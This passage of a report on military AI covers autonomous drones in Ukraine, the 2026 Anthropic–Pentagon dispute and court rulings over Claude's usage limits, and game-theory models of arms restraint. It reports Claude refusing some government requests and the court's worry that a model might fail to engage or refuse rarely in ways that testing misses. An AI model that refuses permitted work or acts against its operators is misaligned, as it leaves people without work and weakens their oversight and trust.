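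In April 2026 Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. That conclusion is probably out of date, at least for experiments, given the reports from Zaporizhzhia and Crimea. Neither government has published how many of these drones it has or how often they pick the wrong target.

### The case for autonomy, and its critics

Ukraine's main justification is that Russia has many more soldiers. CSIS calls removing people from combat an "existential necessity" for the Ukrainian army. Fedorov told Kramer that drones and robots should do the fighting wherever possible because "that is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers". He has also compared autonomous weapons to nuclear ones, arguing that they will protect the countries that have them. President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026 after clashes with generals, some of whom thought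 his plans were unrealistic.

Fedorov told Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides said the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. This is less reassuring given that he also wanted to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, and that the footage Ukraine offers to companies includes people running and hiding from drones.

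The Red Cross and human rights groups object that a machine that decides whom to attack would in effect be interpreting the laws of war. Some Ukrainian developers are cautious for a more immediate reason. One said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (November 2025) that software may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may be wearing the same uniform.

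Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that a drone without a link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators would struggle to establish who was responsible. Investigators learned a lot at Zaporizhzhia only because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and this encryption would also hinder an investigation.

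Some experts answer that a weapon that can identify its target before it strikes is safer than a shell, which can't. This is a reasonable argument for preferring autonomous drones to artillery, but a weaker one for preferring them to fibre-optic drones, whose pilots can watch the target until impact. Better recognition would not have made the Zaporizhzhia attack lawful. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks. If the code did include propane tanks, someone had programmed them in as targets, and a human pilot with the same orders would have flown the drone to the same petrol station.

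## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on a military model

An army that programs its own drones decides what they attack, but it has less control over a commercial language model, because a private company has already trained the model and decided which requests it should refuse. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought, in public and then in two courts, over whether the company could bar the military from using Claude in two ways.

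### The strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's position in an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". One of its seven priority projects is to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives leading commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and exercises that do not meaningfully use AI face a funding review.

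Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a judgment about how much harm the government will accept, and the memorandum gives no estimate of either risk. The judgment applies both to software that drafts supply requests, where speed may well be worth some errors, and to software that helps choose targets.

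Another order bars the Pentagon from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave its AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. A further order gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The ban on tuning is hard to apply. In its first stage of training, a language model only learns to continue text, and developers have to train it further before it answers questions usefully or refuses any request. Training a model to help with every lawful military task also gives it values, in this case the Pentagon's. Whoever writes the objectivity benchmarks will have to decide which values count as ideology.

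### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of their dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed both sides' emails and memos.

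Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use, so it relied on the Pentagon's assurances, much as Microsoft had relied on Unit 8200's.

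In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. This objection concerns alignment and competence, so a better model could remove it. His objection to mass surveillance was partly similar, since he warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of 50 million phones. Its analysts might have time to follow a few thousand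 people. A model that reads every record and summarises each person's week would let the agency follow everyone without any change in the law, and a more capable and obedient model would make this problem worse.

The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross either limit. He described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. An offer to grant exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban, but a commander who has to act quickly could reasonably object to calling a supplier first.

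Matters got worse when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as evidence of a hostile attitude.

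### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

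Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors they could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The war on Iran began the following day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

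Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, since many of its customers also work for the government. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

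The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Amodei reportedly called its safety measures "safety theater" in a memo to staff. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions these agreements but doesn't name the companies or give the terms. If officials followed the January strategy, the agreements allow any lawful use. Anthropic's refusal, like Google's withdrawal from Maven, probably did little to stop the work.

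### Lin's ruling

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. One of the statutes, section 4713, sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains. The company challenged the rest of the government's measures before Lin in San Francisco. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers, but they define the risk differently:

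| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who ruled | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

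On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace".

In August she ruled that section 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. The four-page assessment was dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth had to determine that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any.

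The Pentagon's technical argument also changed during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot reach it, and that any replacement must first pass tests by the Pentagon and the cloud providers. The government offered no contrary evidence. On 17 March Michael was still warning of a shutdown during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future versions.

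Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's assessment had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern during the two years the limits had already applied. The government had also continued to seek Anthropic's help. In April, according to news reports in the case, the NSA, part of the Pentagon, began using the company's new Mythos model.

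Lin also found a breach of due process, because the government acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to accept the two limits, and it remained free to buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington judges were more reluctant to interfere from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against having courts manage military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

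Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense of section 4713, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

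The majority's practical concern was that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges noted that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. The one such case that Lin's order describes is weak evidence about the military version, because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

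By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and on the updates it might supply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

This argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model refuses one in 10,000 military requests of a certain kind. Testers who tried 1,000 such requests would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, and they would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one refusal. If the model refuses only in unusual circumstances, they could miss it however many ordinary requests they tried. Hegseth's 30-day target also leaves them little time for testing.

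But every company's models have this problem. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other such models. Anthropic stood out because it had told the Pentagon which uses it would not accept. If a supplier can be blacklisted for refusing openly, other suppliers have a reason to keep their reservations to themselves, and the Pentagon would learn less about the models it buys.

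Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing. In her dissent, she argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon threaten any contractor that rejected its demands. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", which favors the majority's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malice, which suggests that Congress had something similar in mind.

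### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings do not conflict in how they read the statutes, because a company can manipulate a product without being an adversary who subverts a system. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, where the judges reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. The courts were reviewing different measures, and Lin's case included the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond the Pentagon's own systems. But all these measures arose from the same dispute within a week.

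As a result, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies may still use it, and contractors may use it in other work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or by the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). CCIA, a technology trade association, also worries about the uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

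The full court does not seem to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, especially since this case concerns military supplies.

### New rules from the White House and the Senate

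In June 2026, between the hearing and the rulings, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the White House, the memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval. It also directs them to quickly bring in models from several suppliers, which would reduce any one company's leverage.

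The rule on changes would matter most for a model that runs on its supplier's computers, since the supplier could replace it overnight. The evidence before Lin indicated that Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. The rule does not appear to cover the training a company does before delivery, which was the D.C. Circuit majority's main concern.

The White House also promises that agencies will never use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people". Amodei, however, objected to surveillance that the law does not forbid, which this promise does not cover. The word "lawful" leaves a similar gap for weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress.

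Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records might have helped to explain how the school at Minab ended up on a target list.

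The draft would also forbid AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted the text. Agreement was possible partly because the draft's limits are much weaker than those Anthropic sought. It would permit autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the systems work, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

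### Who should decide

The best argument for the government is the democratic one that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. AFPI, a conservative think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

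Even a short list of prohibitions needs someone to interpret it. The contract would have to specify how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass", and whether a swarm sent against a scattered tank formation is fully autonomous. If the company makes the final decision, it is making military policy. Another company might also add limits that supporters of Anthropic's two might not like, such as a ban on helping a particular ally. A commander with five suppliers could have five sets of rules, and might not remember during an attack which rules apply to which model.

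Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that a supplier who declines to sell something leaves those decisions with the Pentagon. The government can buy from a competitor, build its own model or ask Congress to compel supply, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. Developers also know things about their models that customers do not, and they can warn that a model is unfit for a particular use without taking over military decisions.

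Democratic control is also weaker when the public can't see what the military does. Voters have not seen the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike, for example. Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google acting personally.

The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that could interfere during an operation, and the evidence is that Anthropic could not. The argument also justifies ending a contract whose terms the Pentagon dislikes, but it does much less to justify telling contractors to stop all business with the company. Switching suppliers is harder once troops rely on a product, as the Pentagon's six-month phase-out shows, and this weakens Anthropic's argument that the customer can go elsewhere. A company that may refuse to renew a contract has some influence over a war even if it can't interfere with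 the software.

Neither side's terms would have prevented the strike on the school. People approved the targets in Iran, so Claude's role in Maven does not appear to have crossed either of Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard would not have changed much either, since it has no rule about how old intelligence may be or how long a reviewer must spend on it. Both sets of terms are also hard to enforce, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and the Pentagon's terms would leave the government largely to police itself.

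The dispute also leaves open what a model should do when given an illegal order. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. The Pentagon wants models that do not refuse lawful orders, but "any lawful use" does not specify whether a model should refuse unlawful ones, or who would train it to recognise them.

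## Why governments keep using military AI, and when they have held back

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought from other companies. A government that gives up a military use of AI risks something worse than a lost contract, because its rivals may keep the weapon and use it. This fear explains much of the spending on military AI. But armies also want to need fewer staff, spend less and lose fewer of their own soldiers, and they would want this even if their rivals held back.

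### How one country's defence becomes another's threat

In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain before the First World War. Britain depended on imports and needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear the British fleet whatever Britain intended.

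Jervis argues that the security dilemma nearly disappears when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, so building one rarely alarms a neighbour. Few military uses of AI are as easy to classify. Software that recognises tanks is as useful to an invading army as to a defending one. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan, because communicating with them would be impossible during a war there. Chinese planners would have to assume that the same weapons could attack ports on the mainland, and could use the same argument to justify building their own.

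Officials can make the dilemma worse by overlooking a way out. Jervis cites a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan frontier. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It didn't mention the possibility that neither country would build one.

### A game with two states

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each deciding whether to field a new autonomous weapon. The table shows both rivals' scores for each of the four outcomes, with A's score first. Higher scores are better.

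| | B forgoes the weapon | B fields it |
|---|---|---|
| A forgoes the weapon | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fields it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A scores higher by fielding the weapon, whatever B does. If B forgoes it, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B fields it, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both field the weapon and score 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can happen even if neither government is aggressive or foolish.

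Now suppose the weapon often hits the wrong target, or allies would condemn the first country to field it, so that fielding it alone is worth only 2.5. If either side holds back, the other now does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. But if A expects B to field the weapon, A still prefers fielding it (worth 2) to forgoing it (worth 1), so A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, forgoing the weapon is worth 3q + (1 − q) on average, and fielding it is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q). Forgoing it is better only if q is more than two-thirds. Two governments could therefore both want restraint and still fail to achieve it because each was only 60 percent sure that the other would hold back.

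Inspections can make restraint stable even in the first game, and they don't have to be perfect. Suppose each side has a probability p of catching the other's secret programme. It would then field the weapon itself, leaving the cheater with 2. The expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − p) + 2p, or 4 − 2p, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once p exceeds one half.

A better chance of detection also reduces the trust each side needs. At a 75 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 2.5, the same as fielding the unreliable weapon alone. But A will usually find out in time to respond, so its average score when B cheats rises from 1 to 1.75. A does better by holding back as long as it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same. This assumes A can catch up after it discovers the cheating, which is the main difficulty for a treaty on AI development.

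The scores are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It has two players, while China has to think about India as well as the United States. Each player can only field the weapon or forgo it, though a navy might field a few and use them only far from shipping lanes. The model assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. The two sides play only once, whereas real rivals can punish cheating later. Jervis thinks repeated play makes cooperation easier, especially if states divide a large bargain into small steps so that no single betrayal does much harm. The model also treats each government as one person with one set of interests, and it gives no score to the civilians whom the weapon might hit.

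### Speed, savings and secrecy

Speed can create its own security dilemma. Robert Work, who later created Project Maven, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines could decide faster than people, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes how each side could automate more decisions to keep up with the other, with neither gaining a lasting advantage, until the fighting moves faster than political leaders can follow or stop. He compares this to high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. No authority can halt armies the way regulators can halt trading on every exchange when prices move too fast.

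Military AI can save staff, which appeals to governments whether or not they face a rival. The best-known example is Maven's claimed reduction from 2,000 people to 20. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 drones launched from a single American ship sank a retired frigate while command centres on shore coordinated the attack. The article predicts that such arrangements will change how many sailors a ship needs.

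Governments also want fewer of their own people to die. The U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals, says the Tomahawk cruise missile appealed to presidents partly because it had no pilot whom an enemy could kill or capture. President Clinton used Tomahawks against Iraq, Sudan, Afghanistan and Yugoslavia. Sparing pilots is a benefit, but it also makes attacks politically easier to order, so it may lead to more of them.

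Civilians can already buy much of the technology, including the small Nvidia computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme started with a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, an army can experiment with a weapon without having to decide whether to keep it permanently.

Secrecy lets governments hide weapons, but it also prevents them from proving they have given one up. Even public descriptions can mislead. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts how Lockheed Martin used the word "autonomous" three times in its web description of a new anti-ship missile. After a critical New York Times article in November 2014, the company changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places and later removed that too, though the missile itself had presumably not changed. Scharre concluded from a company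 video that a person chooses the ship and the missile only finds it again, but a rival navy would be unlikely to rely on a promotional video.

Finally, some agencies and companies depend on a programme for their budgets. Robert Kahn wanted money for AI at DARPA whether or not Japan was a threat, and the possible threat helped him get it. Jervis notes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake. A programme office can also rush for reasons unrelated to an enemy. While developing the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

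### The missile the US Navy did not want to fire

American officers have sometimes given up autonomous weapons without a treaty requiring it. The best example is the anti-ship Tomahawk, which the Navy designed to attack Soviet warships far over the horizon. It entered service in 1982, and *Army of None* calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon.

The missile's effective range was about 460 kilometres, much farther than the launching ship could see. Satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders supplied the target's last known position, usually less than an hour old. The missile then took about half an hour to arrive, and nobody could call it back or redirect it during the flight. A warship moving at 55 kilometres an hour could be more than 80 kilometres from that position by then, so the missile flew a search pattern, scanned for the kind of radar its target carried,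 and attacked a ship that seemed to match.

*Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, describes a 1980s simulation in which the Navy's side fired 139 Tomahawk missiles. Only 17 hit the intended ship, though the Navy had wanted 90 percent to do so. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the other 61 apparently hit nothing. About one in ten hits was on a neutral ship. Some officers still thought the missile was worth having, because Soviet captains would have had to worry about an attack at any moment.

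The Navy retired it in 1994. No official explanation seems to be public, but the available accounts agree that targeting was the main weakness. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it could not reliably distinguish an enemy warship from a merchant vessel. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but were unlikely to get permission to fire in a smaller conflict. They also had few missiles and didn't want to waste one on empty sea. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The Naval Institute also says that the fleet at the time could not identify and target ships at such distances.

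The end of the Cold War probably decided when the Navy retired the missile, because it removed the enemy fleet and the only kind of war in which officers would have accepted the risk to merchant ships. Poor targeting alone doesn't explain the timing, since the missile had that weakness throughout its 12 years in service. The Navy also had a better use for the missiles. It had fired 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the 1991 war against Iraq, and it converted the anti-ship version to the same role.

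The Navy gave up the missile because it no longer thought the weapon was worth keeping. It needed no promise from Moscow, so this was not the mutual restraint of the second game, in which A holds back only if it trusts B to do so. The Navy does not seem to have been objecting to autonomy on moral grounds either. Scharre says that nobody at the time recognised the missile's significance as an autonomous weapon.

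This kind of restraint lasts only until the technology improves. McGrath told Scharre that what he most wanted in a future missile was a data link, so that he could communicate with it in flight. Later land-attack Tomahawks have one. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that the Navy was developing an anti-ship Tomahawk again. With a working link, a person can check the target before impact. If an enemy jams the link, the Navy will probably have better software than in the 1980s but face much the same choice.

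### How far military caution goes

The Pentagon also gave up two other weapons like the anti-ship Tomahawk. It cancelled Tacit Rainbow, which was meant to circle in search of radars, and LOCAAS, which was meant to hunt for tanks, before either entered service. In 2006 it ended a joint programme to build a stealthy combat drone, although defence budgets were booming. The Navy continued alone for several years, then settled for a drone that would mainly refuel piloted jets, even though Congress had pressed for a combat drone and Chinese missiles could outrange the jets on American carriers.

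*Army of None* attributes much of this to a culture that resisted giving combat jobs to machines. The machines' unpredictability was a good reason for caution, but a service run largely by pilots also had an interest in keeping pilots. Institutional self-interest can prevent a drone programme from starting, just as it protects one that already exists. The resistance has since weakened, and in 2025 the Air Force began flying prototypes of combat drones meant to accompany its fighters.

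Armed forces are also used to accidents. Scharre's 2021 article reports that accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Accidents during the development of the V-22 aircraft killed 30 people, and the Pentagon went ahead because it wanted the aircraft. Commanders want predictable weapons, but they will accept a fairly unpredictable one if they think they need it badly enough.

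### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that the competition over military AI was not an arms race, though politicians often call it one. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which limits the term to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Bloomberg Government had estimated the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget, far too little to cause such growth.

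Scharre also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so nobody can count it the way navies once counted battleships. Armed forces were slow to adopt it, and he expected its greatest benefits to come from civilian industry. The think tank CEPA adds that there is little agreement on how to measure who is ahead, and that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any conclusion. In a later interview summarised by Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at about 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" among armed forces to learn to use it.

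The argument from small budgets is much weaker now. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group in 2027, more than it requested for the entire Marine Corps. It also wants $29.5 billion for AI computing (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). The two requests total 5.6 percent of a proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget, eight times the share that Scharre cited.

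Much of the $54.6 billion would not pay for AI, though. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion requested for drones, which seems to be largely the same money:

| Purpose | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
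| Autonomous systems that work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and staff | $4.3 billion |

If only the $4.5 billion counts as AI, AI's share of the total budget is 0.3 percent, lower than in 2020. These labels are a poor guide to how much AI a system contains, since a drone that a pilot steers by hand may have hardly any and a jet fighter may have a lot.

The money was also far from certain. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that in October 2026 Hegseth was still asking Congress for about $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous and robotic systems, which he called a one-time investment. The request depends on a special budget procedure through which the administration wants $350 billion for defence. If Congress refuses, the Pentagon may give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap drones, which would not raise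 its total spending.

Wallace's definition concerns that total. The $1.5 trillion proposal is about 50 percent larger than the 2026 budget, which easily passes his threshold for one year. But he also required abnormal growth on the other side, and China's announced defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's smaller recommendation as the largest in American history in real terms, but only 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average. The committee also complains that the Pentagon is slow to buy new technology, as Scharre had observed five years earlier.

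By Wallace's standard, "arms race" is still a doubtful description of spending, but it fits official attitudes better. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy says "speed wins", and its new targeting doctrine says AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor it. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused AI development for safety reasons. In 2021, Scharre worried mainly that such beliefs would lead armed forces to skip tests, regardless of how much they spent. Like the railway memo, talk of a race leaves out the possibility that both sides might stop.

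### Which incentives an agreement could change

An agreement could help most by reducing fear and secrecy. Inspections and exchanges of data would raise p, the chance of catching a cheater, and give each side more reason to trust the other. Public condemnation could also make a weapon less valuable to a state that fields it alone, as in the second game. Such condemnation affected Lockheed Martin's choice of words, though perhaps nothing more.

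The speed of military AI is harder to limit by agreement. Two governments could agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions, or to build in pauses like the trading halts on stock exchanges, and in peacetime both might welcome the extra time. During a battle, however, either could gain by removing the pauses, and the other might not find out until it was too late to respond.

No agreement would make soldiers' lives less valuable or civilian computers more expensive. Suppose the weapon in the first game also saves its owner staff and casualties worth 1.5 points, whether or not the rival has it. If both sides field it, each scores 3.5, more than the 3 they would get from mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to sign a treaty, however good the inspections are. Many armies probably see logistics software and cheap drone guidance in much this way. A treaty has better prospects for systems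 whose main benefit comes from putting the rival at a disadvantage, such as those that help a country strike before its rival can react.

The interests of agencies and contractors are mostly a domestic matter, so a legislature can cut a programme's budget or set conditions for its approval without waiting for a rival state to agree. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an autonomous weapon. The group argues that by the time a system is in the field, its design has largely determined how well anyone can oversee it. The requirement would also give a programme office a reason to finish its tests, because it could not spend the money until it had.

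## What made earlier arms control succeed or fail

Governments that agree to limit their weapons usually remain rivals. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that a country's military relationship with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, making the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and limiting the violence if war comes. Schelling and Halperin therefore saw arms control as part of military strategy.

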